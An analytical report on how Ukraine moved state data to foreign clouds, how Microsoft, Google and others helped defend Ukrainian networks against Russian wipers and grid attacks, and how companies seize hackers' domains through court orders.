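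The timing also counts against the strongest version of the claim. Russian forces withdrew from around Kyiv in early April 2022, before Microsoft's ten weeks were over, so the government got through the most dangerous part of the invasion while much of its data was still being moved. Some essential registers may already have been abroad by then, but Kyiv did not fall, and the government never had to rebuild itself from them in exile. Such a precaution can be well worth taking even if it is never needed, but nobody can observe how Ukraine would have fared without it.

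The autumn of 2026 offers a better comparison. Russia repeatedly struck data centres in Kyiv from 23 September, and the prime minister said about ten were damaged that month, according to Pervak's *About 10 data centres damaged in Kyiv in September by Russian attacks*. One strike damaged a data centre belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup, which kept all its services running from backup sites. A strike the next day forced another company, Cosmonova, to shut its data centre, and several television channels went off the air, as Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) reported. Vitalii Balashov, a deputy minister of digital transformation, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Is a communications "blackout" possible?* (2026) that companies that had already duplicated their systems came through much more easily, and that in most cases customers'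 data survived.

This supports keeping copies in several distant places. It is weaker evidence for foreign clouds in particular, because Datagroup's backup sites may have been in Ukraine and the damage at the two companies may have differed.

A safe copy of the data also doesn't help people who cannot connect to it. On 23 September, Ukraine's courts lost their online services for more than two hours because a Russian attack caused an outage at a backbone provider, a company that carries traffic between networks. CircleID's *Russian Attack Disrupts Internet and Digital Services Across Kyiv* reported that about 100,000 households had internet problems after the attack.

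### Kyivstar and the state registers

Hackers can do serious damage even when missiles can't reach the data. On 12 December 2023 they attacked Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telephone company, with about 24 million mobile subscribers. Millions of people lost phone and internet service, and air-raid warning systems failed in the Kyiv and Sumy regions. Illia Vitiuk, who led the cybersecurity department of Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been in Kyivstar's systems since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. Ukraine attributed the attack to Sandworm, a GRU hacking group. Kyivstar's parent company put the damage at about $90 million.

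Kyivstar is a private company and was not part of the government's migration, so the attack does not count as a failure of that migration. The attack does show the limits of copying data abroad. A telephone network needs masts, cables and control systems in the country it serves, and a copy of its customer records in Germany cannot carry calls. Anyone with administrator control over a virtual server, the kind of simulated computer that clouds rent out, can also easily erase it.

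The attack on the state registers is more relevant to the migration. On 19 December 2024 hackers disrupted the registers that Ukraine's Ministry of Justice runs, including those for property rights, companies, births and marriages. Notaries could not complete property sales while the systems were down. Officials blamed Russia. A pro-Russian group called XakNet claimed that it had deleted the main databases along with backup copies on servers in Poland. Its claim about the backups may be false or exaggerated. The ministry restored the registers in stages over the following weeks, which suggests that at least one usable copy of the data survived.

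In March 2022, Transparency International Ukraine listed the property and company registers among those the government could now copy abroad. When hackers shut both down nearly three years later, no foreign copy took over immediately. The government may have stored copies abroad, but it had not arranged for these services to continue without a long interruption.

Storing a copy abroad protects data from missiles, but protection from hackers depends on who controls the copy. If the same administrator accounts manage both the original and the backup, a hacker who steals those accounts can delete both. Automatic copying can also pass deletions or corrupted records on to the backup. The usual precautions are to keep some copies that nobody can change for a fixed period, put them under separate accounts, and practise restoring them.

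Public clouds offer tools for protecting data, but the customer has to use them. Under the Ministry of Digital Transformation's draft strategy, the cloud company would secure the buildings and equipment, and the public body would manage its own settings, data and access rights.

### Foreign law, dependence and the bill

A Ukrainian register on an Amazon server in Germany is subject to German law, and Amazon must also obey American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. If only Ukraine has the keys to an encrypted backup, the company can hand over only unreadable data. Working registers are harder to protect this way, because servers usually have to decrypt records to search or change them.

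The other risk is dependence on the supplier. Tetiana Khabibrakhmanova, who heads the Ukrainian Alliance for Digital Sovereignty, opposes moving critical data and services abroad completely. She wants the main systems to stay in Ukraine, with backup sites both inside and outside the country. She explained in Melnyk's *What are the risks of moving state services abroad?* (2026) that Ukraine could otherwise lose some control over who has access to the data, and over how quickly it could restore a service if a provider changed its terms or cut off access. The ministry also warns that relying on one supplier makes moving systems more expensive and budgets less predictable. A public body that has built its software around one company's tools may have to rewrite it before it can leave.

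Free services also end. Cloud storage is rented, so somebody has to keep paying for it, whereas a donated server may work for years. By June 2022, Microsoft had announced $239 million in aid to Ukraine, including $107 million of free services. In its draft strategy, the ministry forecasts that public spending on cloud services will rise by 12 to 15 per cent a year from 2026 to 2028, and it expects to fund its plans from state and local budgets and foreign aid.

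The companies gained too. Maxwell told the Los Angeles Times that other countries, especially in East Asia, had become interested in keeping backups abroad. In June 2026, while a new Ukrainian cloud bill was pending, Amazon co-hosted a closed meeting on cloud policy with Ukrainian officials and others, according to 24 Kanal's *Cloud services in Ukraine* (2026). Such lobbying is common, but Amazon already held data for the government it was lobbying.

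Ukraine has since tried to replace its emergency permissions with permanent rules. In February 2025 the Cabinet allowed state data to stay in foreign clouds after the war and introduced security requirements, a standard contract and a catalogue of approved providers. Public bodies could still buy from unlisted providers during a short transition period, which the Cabinet extended in December 2025 to the end of 2026. The American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine welcomed the delay. Its statement, *Cabinet of Ministers Extended Transitional Period for Public Procurement of Cloud Services*, notes that many state systems rely on global providers and that Ukraine's requirements still needed to be aligned with the international standards those companies follow. Almost four years after the migration, the state apparently still depended on foreign clouds that had not completed its approval process.

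### Data embassies

Estonia made different arrangements in peacetime. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to set up a "data embassy", which holds copies of essential Estonian databases in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg government. Estonia owns and controls the servers. Luxembourg has promised that its officials will not enter the premises without Estonia's permission, and that the equipment and data will be immune from search and seizure.

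A state with an ordinary cloud contract relies on a company that must obey its own government. With a data embassy, the state relies on a treaty with the host country, and no American company controls the servers. But Estonia has to buy and maintain its own equipment, and it cannot add capacity as quickly as a cloud customer can. Negotiating such a treaty also takes time, which Ukraine did not have in February 2022. A data embassy is no safer from hackers than any other data centre if its administrators are careless.

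Ukraine now wants to combine the two approaches. In its draft strategy, the Ministry of Digital Transformation proposes to keep state secrets and other highly sensitive data in a national cloud of fortified data centres, some of them underground. It would use commercial clouds for less sensitive work and data embassies for backups of the most critical data. *Ministry of Digital Transformation presents new concept for storing state data* (Petrovych, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the ministry was negotiating with Luxembourg and other countries but had not chosen a host or decided whether to rent capacity or install its own equipment. The ministry insisted that a copy of all state data remain in Ukraine.

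The ministry's draft overstates the legal protection by wrongly treating the premises of a Ukrainian embassy as Ukrainian sovereign territory. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, the host country's officials may not enter an embassy without permission, but the land remains part of the host country. Balashov was more careful in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Ukraine plans to create a data centre abroad for state data* (2026), he said the planned data centre would have a status similar to an embassy's but that Ukrainian law would not apply there. Ukraine and the host country would therefore have to agree on which law governs the data and whether any foreign court could demand it.

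Keeping the main systems in Ukraine is also risky, because strikes can damage data centres there. Balashov named the Ukrainian company Parkovyi as a possible provider of backups abroad. A few weeks earlier, Parkovyi had announced that the strikes of 1 October had damaged its Kyiv data centre too badly to reopen.

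## How much of Ukraine's cyber defence did companies provide, and how well did it work?

Storing copies of data abroad did not protect the computers that officials, bankers and engineers were still using in Ukraine. Protecting those meant detecting attacks while they were under way, working out how the malicious software functioned and blocking it on thousands of machines. Companies did much of this work in 2022, and Microsoft was the most visible of them. It is harder to tell how much difference they made, because Ukraine and its allies had also prepared, Russia did not always attack as hard as people had expected, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

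### FoxBlade

On 23 February 2022, hours before the invasion, analysts at Microsoft's Threat Intelligence Center detected a wiper they had never seen before. It appeared to target ministries and financial institutions, according to a New York Times account reproduced in OODA Loop's *As Tanks Rolled Into Ukraine, So Did Malware* (2022). Microsoft named the wiper FoxBlade (other companies call it HermeticWiper) and attributed it to Sandworm, the GRU group behind NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to other countries in 2017 and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

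Microsoft told the Ukrainian government immediately and advised it on how to stop the wiper, according to the company's *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine*. Within three hours it had also written detection signatures and added them to Defender, its endpoint protection. A signature describes recognisable features of a malicious file, such as a distinctive stretch of code. Once a computer running Defender has downloaded the signature over the internet, it can recognise and block the file without anyone visiting the machine. But a signature can't restore a disk the wiper has already erased, and it doesn't help a computer that is offline or uses another company's product. ESET, a Slovak security company, and Symantec found the same wiper that day.

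Microsoft also contacted Anne Neuberger, the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber matters. Pell's *Private-Sector Cyber Defense in Armed Conflict* (2022) explains that Neuberger helped the company share details of the code with other countries, in case it spread to NATO's armed forces or European banks. The fear was reasonable, because ESET and Symantec reported the wiper in Latvia and Lithuania as well as Ukraine. In the workshop that Grossman and colleagues wrote up, a participant recalled that officials and companies had alerted all 30 NATO allies to a new wiper in the hours before the invasion.

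The scale of the attack is less clear. In June 2022 Microsoft counted 19 government bodies and infrastructure operators among FoxBlade's targets. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Ukraine conflict is 'the first hybrid war'* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has also spoken of up to 300, though he may have been counting something other than organisations. Microsoft reported how quickly it wrote the signature, but not how many computers it saved.

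The hackers soon moved on to other programs, and by June Microsoft had seen them try eight. Since a signature for one program may not catch the next, the company also used defences that don't depend on recognising a particular file. One was a Defender feature called controlled folder access, which stops untrusted programs from changing files in protected folders. An organisation's own administrators normally switch it on, but in wartime it could be dangerous for them to reach the machines. The Ukrainian government therefore adopted special legal measures that allowed Microsoft to switch it on remotely across the government and the rest of the country, a kind of control over computers that few states have given a foreign company.

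Microsoft also used technology from RiskIQ, a company it had bought, to find Ukrainian devices with unpatched vulnerabilities, and gave the results to the government for free. In March, its machine-learning models blocked a wiper at a shipping company in Lviv without human help. The models combined signals from the shipping company's network and Microsoft's cloud, so this method didn't work for organisations that kept their systems disconnected from the cloud.

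### The attack on the power grid

Six weeks after FoxBlade, Sandworm tried to cut off electricity to part of Ukraine. It used Industroyer2, a new version of a program that had caused a blackout in Kyiv in December 2016. Industroyer2 could send commands in IEC-104, a standard language for controlling equipment in electrical substations. The attack targeted eight high-voltage substations, according to the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, an American government programme that studies attacks on industrial equipment.

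ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022) reconstructs the timeline of the planned attack. The hackers built the Industroyer2 malware on 23 March. On Friday 8 April, at 14:58 Universal Time, they released wipers on the energy company's Windows, Linux and Solaris computers. Four minutes later, one of the hackers scheduled Industroyer2 to run at 16:10, which was 19:10 in Ukraine. Another wiper was due to run at 16:20 to destroy the evidence on the same machine. ESET believed the wipers were also meant to stop engineers from regaining control of the substations and restoring the power.

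CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, gave ESET samples of the malicious software to analyse, and together they helped the energy company secure its network. A deputy energy minister said a successful attack would have left two million people without power, The Times of Israel reported in *Ukraine says it thwarted ‘serious’ Russian hack against its power grid*.

Sources disagree about the outcome. MITRE ATT&CK's *Industroyer2* (2023), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, states that defenders discovered the program before it ran and that it had no impact. But Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, acknowledged that it had disrupted one component of the management systems. An early CERT-UA report had said that the hackers briefly switched off nine stations. Zhora called that report preliminary and maintained that the defenders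 had deflected the attack, according to CyberScoop.

The defenders seem to have prevented a large blackout, although Zhora said the hackers had entered the power company's networks before the end of February. ESET did not know how they got in, and its account does not make clear which step stopped the attack, so it is difficult to divide the credit between ESET and CERT-UA.

Sandworm succeeded in causing a power cut in Ukraine that October, during a wave of missile strikes. Mandiant, which investigated, found that the hackers had sent their commands through control software already installed at the site. They therefore didn't need a special program like Industroyer2, which defenders might have recognised.

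### Who else helped, and who paid

According to the London think tank Chatham House, Google offered protection from distributed denial-of-service attacks to Ukrainian government websites and to embassies around the world. In such an attack, many computers send a site so many requests that it can't respond to real visitors. Hackers used one to take the sites of Ukraine's defence ministry, its armed forces and two large banks offline on 15 February 2022, before the invasion. A company with a very large network can protect a site by receiving the traffic in its place, filtering it and passing on the genuine requests.

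Cloudflare, an American company that carries and filters web traffic, also prepared for the possibility that Russian troops would capture its equipment. *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense* (Beecroft, 2022), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that the company moved encryption keys elsewhere and set up local servers to become unusable if anyone disconnected them. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, provided security services and worked with the French government to give Ukraine more than $5 million worth of secure wireless equipment and software, including firewalls. Mandiant's analysts published research on Industroyer2 and on how the GRU was changing its methods.

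Smaller companies had less experience dealing with a government at war, and Ukrainian officials had to make and renew many separate requests. Greg Rattray and Matthew Murray founded the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative to bring the two sides together. The group asks Ukrainian agencies and state-owned companies what they need and looks for firms that can provide it. In November 2022 it became part of CRDF Global, an American non-profit. The collaborative's members worked for free or were funded by philanthropic grants.

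Governments paid for some of the other help. Under a British programme, Ukrainian agencies assigned work to cybersecurity companies and the Foreign Office paid for it. The American aid agency USAID also funded private cybersecurity services. Microsoft, Google and Amazon covered some costs themselves and recovered others from Western governments.

Participants in a workshop described by Grossman and colleagues compared a £6.35 million British package from November 2022 with the more than $400 million that Microsoft had committed by that month. The comparison exaggerates Microsoft's share of the cyber defence. Microsoft's total covered much more than security, including cloud services, and the company set the value of its own services. Supplying one more customer costs a software company far less than the list price. The British figure covered a single programme and excluded the work of intelligence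 agencies.

### Microsoft's figures

Microsoft's June 2022 report, *Defending Ukraine*, contains the best-known statistics on the first four months of the cyber conflict. They cover two campaigns, one to destroy data inside Ukraine and one to break into organisations abroad, mainly to spy on them.

| Figure | What Microsoft counted | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 48 organisations in Ukraine | Agencies and businesses that hackers tried to attack with destructive software | How many of the attacks succeeded |
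| 128 organisations in 42 other countries | Targets of Russian attempts to break in | How many attempts Microsoft missed |
| 29 per cent | Attempts outside Ukraine that succeeded | The success rate inside Ukraine |
| A quarter of those successes | Intrusions in which Microsoft confirmed data theft | How many thefts it could not confirm |

The 29 per cent figure covers only countries other than Ukraine, so it doesn't measure how well Ukraine's defences worked. Microsoft confirmed theft in a quarter of that 29 per cent, or about 7 per cent of all attempts. The company warned that its figures probably understated Russia's success because most of the victims kept their data on-premises, where Microsoft could see less.

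Microsoft wrote that defences in Ukraine itself had withstood attacks far more often than they had failed, but it gave no success rate. The claim may be true, since the company saw many attacks that never became public. Outsiders can't check it without knowing how many attacks there were and what each one did.

Microsoft also used the figures to argue for cloud computing. It had detected no Russian intrusions in Estonia, which had adopted cloud services, while Latvia and Lithuania together accounted for 14 per cent of the intrusions it detected outside Ukraine. But three countries are too few to show that the cloud made the difference, and Russian agencies may have had other reasons to concentrate on Latvia and Lithuania.

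Researchers sharply criticised the report. Pell recounts that a CyberScoop reporter interviewed a dozen experts on cyber conflict, all of whom faulted Microsoft for not publishing the technical evidence behind its conclusions. Some wanted data to support its attribution of different kinds of attack to different Russian agencies. Thomas Rid, a historian of cyber conflict, objected to the claim that Russia had combined cyber and conventional weapons in its assault on a nuclear power plant. Microsoft based this claim on having seen Russian hackers moving through the plant owner's network on 2 March 2022, the day before troops attacked. This doesn't establish that the hackers had reached the plant's own systems or were working with the troops.

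Rid's objection to Microsoft's interpretation is sound, but the company's observations may well be accurate. Pell still considered Microsoft one of the best sources on Russian operations in the war because of its access.

### How much credit do the companies deserve?

Beecroft concludes that only the companies that owned and ran the most widely used digital services could defend Ukraine on the scale required. Ukrainian officials believed foreign help in general had been vital, and he says the attack on the power grid might have done strategic harm without it. Eight of the ten people he thanks for interviews worked for the companies, so his evidence is not fully independent of them. But even these interviewees were cautious about claiming lasting success. None of the companies could see all the Russian operations, and spying is especially hard to detect because the victim's computers keep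 working.

Some participants at the workshop thought companies had led the defence and governments had supported them. Others asked whether the triumphant accounts were overstated, and whether anyone knew which activities had made a real difference. Participants also noted that the Ukrainian government chose what outsiders could see. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had itself helped to defend Ukraine, funded the event.

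Several attacks did get through. *A Parallel Terrain*, a study by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, another think tank, describes how hackers cut the network of Ukrtelecom, Ukraine's largest landline operator, to 13 per cent of its capacity in March 2022. They also disrupted Triolan, an internet provider, on the day of the invasion and again on 9 March. Repairs took longer because some of the equipment was in areas with fighting.

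The effects of even a successful attack can be hard to judge. In March 2022 Zhora said the attack on the satellite company Viasat had caused "a really huge loss in communications", but in September he said the armed forces relied mainly on landlines and used satellites as a backup. Ukrainian officials had reasons to stress the damage at some times and their resilience at others.

#### Ukraine's own preparation

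Ukraine had more experience of Russian cyberattacks than any other country. Hackers had cut off electricity there in 2015 and 2016, and the NotPetya malware followed in 2017. In 2014, government agencies coordinated poorly and had little contact with industry. *Cyber Security—Partnership between Defence, Society and Private Companies* (Warren, Bartley and colleagues) gives much of the credit for Ukraine's preparedness to the reforms the government made after that. Telephone companies prepared too. Lifecell moved important equipment from the east of the country to the west, and in March 2022 the three main mobile operators began letting each other's customers use their networks for free. But preparation was uneven, and the government left moving its data abroad until late and had to rush.

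#### Help from allied states

The United States had been helping Ukraine for years before the invasion. In December 2021 US Cyber Command sent a team to Kyiv to search Ukrainian networks for intruders, its largest such operation until then. Neuberger said that the Americans gave Ukraine a list of targets that the Russians had already compromised. They paid particular attention to energy systems, while the team in Kyiv concentrated on military and transport networks. Foreign specialists left before the invasion, but the fixes they had helped to make remained in place. Public accounts probably overstate the companies' share of the work, because agencies keep most of what they do secret while companies advertise it.

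#### Russian choices

Russia may not have needed to destroy much by hacking when it could use missiles, and it had reasons to leave some networks working. Chatham House observes that Russian forces initially spared most mobile phone infrastructure, which fitted a plan to seize the country and run it. Russian troops also used the networks, and Russian intelligence may have been listening to Ukrainian calls. The GRU kept destroying data, and security companies identified at least 16 wipers in the first year. But the GRU came to prefer simple wipers that it could build quickly and throw away. Except in some cases involving FoxBlade, the wipers didn't spread by themselves, so Russia avoided another NotPetya.

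These explanations are compatible, and each accounts for different events. Russian restraint cannot explain why the attack on the power grid failed, because the hackers plainly intended to cause a blackout. Restraint better explains the summer of 2022, when Russia carried out few destructive attacks and returned to spying. The drop in attacks that summer is therefore not evidence that defenders were blocking more of them.

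In November 2022 Beecroft warned that Russia might need many months to prepare another complex operation, so worse attacks could follow. The attack on Kyivstar in 2023 fitted that warning, since the hackers had spent months inside the company's systems first. Ukraine's early success in cyber defence was therefore probably due in part to Russia having few such operations ready in 2022. Companies were indispensable for quickly protecting large numbers of computers, but they were much less successful at finding intruders who waited before attacking.

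### Would companies do it again?

The help in 2022 was largely improvised, and governments have since tried to organise it. In December 2023 Ukraine and a group of Western states, including the United States, formally launched the Tallinn Mechanism, which matches Ukraine's requests for civilian cyber aid with donors. But in 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, one of the agencies that had paid private companies to protect Ukrainian networks. Microsoft's totals from 2022 are therefore a poor guide to the help Ukraine can count on in 2026.

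Free help from companies is also hard to sustain in a long war. Microsoft or Google can absorb the cost for years, but smaller firms can't, and shareholders may eventually object. Chatham House advises companies to decide in advance how long they are prepared to stay, because withdrawing in the middle of a war would damage their reputation. The problem arose as early as 2022, when SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Starlink in Ukraine.

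The companies' motives all favoured helping Ukraine. Beecroft's interviewees wanted to protect civilians and a democracy, and their employers could also demonstrate their products and improve their standing with governments and staff. Most of the companies were based in countries that supported Ukraine. They would have much less to gain from helping a country to which Washington was indifferent or hostile, and American law might even forbid it. The interviewees generally saw the defence of Ukraine as an exceptional response to unusual circumstances.

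Policymakers ask about Taiwan most often. Participants in the workshop overwhelmingly rejected easy comparisons with Ukraine, a large country that borders several friendly states and whose invader had prepared badly. Taiwan is an island that relies mainly on undersea cables for its internet connections. If China cut them, a company might write a malware signature within three hours and still be unable to deliver it to most of the computers that needed it.

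Companies would also have more to lose in a conflict involving China. Some lost a lot of money when they left Russia in 2022, but China is far more important to many large technology companies as a market and a place to manufacture. Chatham House thinks the threat of losing this business could decide whether a company helps at all. A company could also have customers on both sides.

Governments could reduce this uncertainty by paying companies in advance to be available in a crisis, an idea that came up at the workshop. DFRLab proposes that the United States track what its companies provide to Ukraine and create a fund to support them, so that no essential service depends on a single supplier. A contract would be a firmer commitment to the threatened country than goodwill. But it would also make the companies more like arms manufacturers, and Beecroft expects many of them to prefer a looser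 relationship with governments.

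## How can a company shut down another state's hacking operation?

Blocking an attack leaves the hackers free to try again with the same equipment, so companies also target the equipment, which is known as disruption. Even intelligence services rent servers, register domain names and open email accounts, mostly with private companies, and those suppliers can cut them off without breaking into anything. The hackers usually come back, though. After the largest joint seizure of a Russian group's domains, in October 2024, the group was trying a new method within about six weeks.

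### Measures that need no court

The mildest measure is to close the hackers' accounts. Terms of service normally forbid hacking, so a provider can close an account once it is satisfied that the customer has broken them, without proving which state the customer works for. AI developers close accounts on the same basis when state hackers misuse their models. But the hackers lose only what they kept with that provider, and they can open new accounts.

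Companies also warn victims, who can then change their passwords and search their systems for intruders. Microsoft said in July 2019 that over the previous year it had told nearly 10,000 customers that state-backed hackers had targeted or compromised them.

Patching a vulnerability closes it to every hacking group at once. In March 2021 Microsoft released patches for four vulnerabilities that a Chinese group was using to break into on-premises servers running Exchange, its email server software. The owners had to install the patches themselves, and the patches did not remove backdoors that hackers had already planted. The following month the FBI obtained a warrant and deleted backdoors from hundreds of American servers without first asking the owners, whose consent Microsoft would have needed.

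When hackers rely on another company's services, the company tracking them can ask that supplier to act. Reputable suppliers often agree, but some hosting companies advertise that they ignore complaints. A court can order suppliers to comply, at least those within its jurisdiction.

### A Microsoft lawsuit, step by step

In 2010, Microsoft pioneered the use of court orders to disrupt hacking operations, according to *Google Sharpens Its Cyber Knife*, an article in a Risky Business cybersecurity newsletter. It first targeted criminals who controlled networks of hijacked computers. In August 2016, it went to a federal court in Virginia to use the same method against Strontium, its name at the time for the GRU group also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear.

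Microsoft did not know the hackers' names, so it sued "John Does 1 and 2". American courts let a plaintiff begin a case this way and identify the defendants later. Suing unnamed individuals also meant that Microsoft did not have to prove that the Russian state was responsible, or overcome the immunity that generally protects foreign states from lawsuits.

The complaint relied mainly on computer-misuse and trademark law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes intrusion a crime and also lets victims sue intruders. Trademark law let Microsoft object to domains that imitated its product names and to fake login pages that carried its logos. These claims are useful because the company is itself injured, even when the hackers are after a customer's email.

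Microsoft then asked the judge for a temporary restraining order without telling the defendants, and the court kept the papers sealed. A judge normally hears both sides first, but hackers who learn of a case can move to new domains within hours. Such an order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it, and the company needs a further ruling to keep control after it expires.

The order applied to the companies that run the internet's address system and required nothing of the hackers. Each domain ending in .com, for example, has an entry in a central registry run by Verisign, a company based in Virginia. Under a seizure order, Verisign changes the entry so that the domain leads to a Microsoft server called a sinkhole. A victim who clicks on a link in an old phishing email (one that tricks people into giving up their passwords) no longer reaches the fake login page. Malware that contacts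 the domain for instructions also reaches Microsoft, so the hackers lose contact with the infected computer unless they have another channel. Microsoft can also see which internet addresses are still trying to connect and use them to find and warn victims.

Finally, Microsoft had to notify the defendants, which it did by email and on a public website. None of them appeared in court. In 2017 the judge issued a permanent injunction and appointed a monitor who could approve the seizure of further domains, so Microsoft did not need a new lawsuit each time the group registered more.

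Mistakes are more likely when a court hears only one side. In June 2014, in a case about criminal malware, a court gave Microsoft control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a company with many legitimate customers. No-IP said that 1.8 million of them lost service. Microsoft blamed a technical error and returned the domains within days.

### How quickly the Russian groups came back

The Daily Beast reported that by July 2017 Microsoft had taken 70 domains from Strontium and had used traffic to the sinkhole to identify 122 victims it had not known about. The group kept registering new domains. In August 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had used the process 12 times in two years, against 84 sites.

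Microsoft then seized domains much less often. By April 2022 it had acted 15 times against more than 100 domains, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft dogs Strontium domains to stop attacks on Ukraine* (2022). That was only three more actions in over three and a half years. Strontium had meanwhile changed its methods. Microsoft reported in September 2020 that the group, which had relied mainly on phishing in 2016, was now guessing passwords on a large scale. This doesn't require a domain that imitates Microsoft. The seizures may have encouraged the change, but automated guessing also let the group attack many accounts with little effort.

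On 6 April 2022, six weeks into the invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft obtained a court order to take control of seven more Strontium domains. The group had been using them against Ukrainian institutions, including media organisations, and against government bodies and think tanks in the United States and the European Union. Less than a month later, Google reported that the same group was sending Ukrainians a new program that stole passwords from their browsers. Nobody outside the group knows how long it took to replace the domains, but losing them did not stop its work in Ukraine. Microsoft described the Strontium attacks as a small part of the Russian activity it was seeing there.

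The action against Star Blizzard in October 2024 was larger. This group, also known as Callisto or COLDRIVER, works for the FSB, Russia's security service. Microsoft's *Protecting democratic institutions from cyber threats* (2024) describes an order from a federal court in Washington, D.C. that let the company seize 66 domains. The Justice Department seized another 41 at the same time in a separate action, according to CBS News, bringing the total to 107.

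Microsoft had seen Star Blizzard target more than 30 civil society groups, including journalists' organisations and think tanks, between January 2023 and August 2024. It sued jointly with an association that helps non-profits share information about threats, and Citizen Lab reported that the digital rights group Access Now gave the court statements from Russian victims. The government's court papers dealt with other targets, including former American intelligence employees and military contractors, so the two actions together covered more of the group's work than either would have alone.

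Microsoft did not expect the seizures to end the group's operations. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft and US Government Disrupt Russian Star Blizzard Operations*, the company argued that rebuilding takes time and resources. At about $10 each, 107 new domains would cost only roughly $1,070, but the hackers also have to set up servers and new false identities, and their targets may by then be more suspicious.

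Star Blizzard moved quickly to new domains. Microsoft's *Star Blizzard increases sophistication and evasion in ongoing attacks* (2023) notes in a later update that by mid-November the group had also changed its methods. It now sent people a code that supposedly let them join a WhatsApp group but actually gave the hackers access to their WhatsApp messages. By January 2025, Microsoft and the Justice Department had taken down more than 180 sites. The group has since become faster. Google reported that after it exposed one of the group's malicious programs in May 2025, the hackers were using a replacement within five days.

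The October seizures probably disrupted some of Star Blizzard's work in the last weeks before the American presidential election, which was one reason for their timing. Nobody can tell whether they prevented a particular theft. It is more certain that the sinkholes help to find victims, who can then protect themselves even if the hackers return.

### Google's disruption unit

Google had less experience with such work. Risky Business counted two earlier court-backed takedowns, of Glupteba in 2021 and BadBox 2.0 in July 2025, both networks of hijacked devices. In August 2025 Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told a conference that the company was setting up a unit for what she called "legal and ethical disruption", CyberScoop reported.

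Google's cyber disruption unit was active before its official launch in March 2026. In January, Google disrupted IPIDEA, which *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal* (Uren, 2026) describes as the world's largest residential proxy network. These networks sell access to household internet connections, which hackers use to make their traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. Taking one down can affect many hacking groups at once.

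In February Google acted against UNC2814, the suspected Chinese espionage group that sent its commands through a Google spreadsheet. Reuters' *Google Disrupts Chinese Group That Hacked At Least 53 Entities* (2026) repeats Google's count of 53 victims but doesn't independently confirm it, because Google supplied the findings. Google Threat Intelligence Group confirmed infections in 42 countries and suspected them in at least 20 more.

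Closing the spreadsheet accounts and cloud projects removed the hackers' access through their backdoor. But the hackers had also installed a program on a victim's system that opened an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, so Google and its partners had to disable other equipment too. They redirected the group's current domains and its old ones, because old domains can reveal computers that were infected years earlier. Google warned that the hackers could easily adapt the backdoor to another company's spreadsheets.

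Google thought UNC2814 would struggle to regain such wide access quickly. This is plausible because, although the hackers can replace a domain for a few dollars, they would have to break into dozens of telephone companies again, and Google has now warned those companies' staff.

Google's officials call this work defensive. DiMolfetta's *Google launches threat disruption unit, stops short of calling it ‘offensive’* reports that the unit cuts off the routes hackers use and does not break into foreign networks. Staying out of those networks also keeps the company within American law.

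### Where the law stops

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and it contains no exception for self-defence. If hackers steal a company's designs and store them on a rented server in another country, the company commits a crime by breaking into that server to delete the files, even though the files are its own. Breaking into a server in this way is called "hacking back". Many other countries have similar laws, so the company might also break the law of the country where the server is.

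The ban also protects bystanders. The hackers may be using a server they broke into at a school or small business, and deleting its files or shutting it down could harm the owner.

Once a sinkhole has redirected infected computers to Microsoft's server for instructions, Microsoft could in some cases tell the malware to delete itself. But that would change other people's computers, so Microsoft would need the owners' permission or clear legal authority.

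The authorities have not always enforced the ban strictly. Nobody prosecuted Google's engineers for gaining access to the computer in Taiwan during their investigation of the 2009 attack, although they may have broken the law if its owner had not agreed.

### Should companies be allowed to hit back?

Supporters of a change in the law argue that the government can't deal with all the hackers who attack Americans. Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer, says the FBI can pursue only the most important groups, while the NSA and Cyber Command have priorities other than crime. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) reports that Uren thinks companies could plausibly fill the gap. They often see an attack first, and they employ people with the necessary skills. Hacking could also reach servers that American courts cannot, such as those of a Russian hosting company that ignores foreign orders.

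Opponents worry that a company that strikes back quickly may hit an innocent party or the wrong state, because identifying the attacker takes months in difficult cases and hackers plant false evidence. The company may also destroy a server that an intelligence agency is secretly watching. The law firm Steptoe warns in *Private Sector Hackers* that American operations against criminals could lead hostile states, which sometimes work with criminals, to step up their own attacks. The companies taking part could then be among the targets.

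Other governments may also regard private hacking from the United States as a breach of their sovereignty. *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations* (Roussey, 2026) argues that private hack-backs are unacceptable to France and that the international community should not allow them. In 2018 France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration whose signatories, including Microsoft and Google, pledged to prevent companies from hacking back.

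The case for using companies is stronger against criminals than against state-backed groups. Many criminals escape because no agency has time for them, whereas Cyber Command already operates against foreign governments' hackers. Hacking back would also not stop a state-backed group from recovering, since an intelligence service can replace a wiped server much as it replaces a seized domain.

### Privateers as a model

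Some American politicians want to revive letters of marque, government licences that allowed privateers (the owners and crews of private armed ships) to attack and capture enemy vessels. If a court ruled that a capture was lawful, the privateers could profit from the ship and its cargo. The US Constitution allows Congress to grant such letters, but according to a statement from Representative David Schweikert's office, quoted in The National (2026), the federal government has not issued any since the War of 1812, apart from an unusual case involving an airship in the Second World War.

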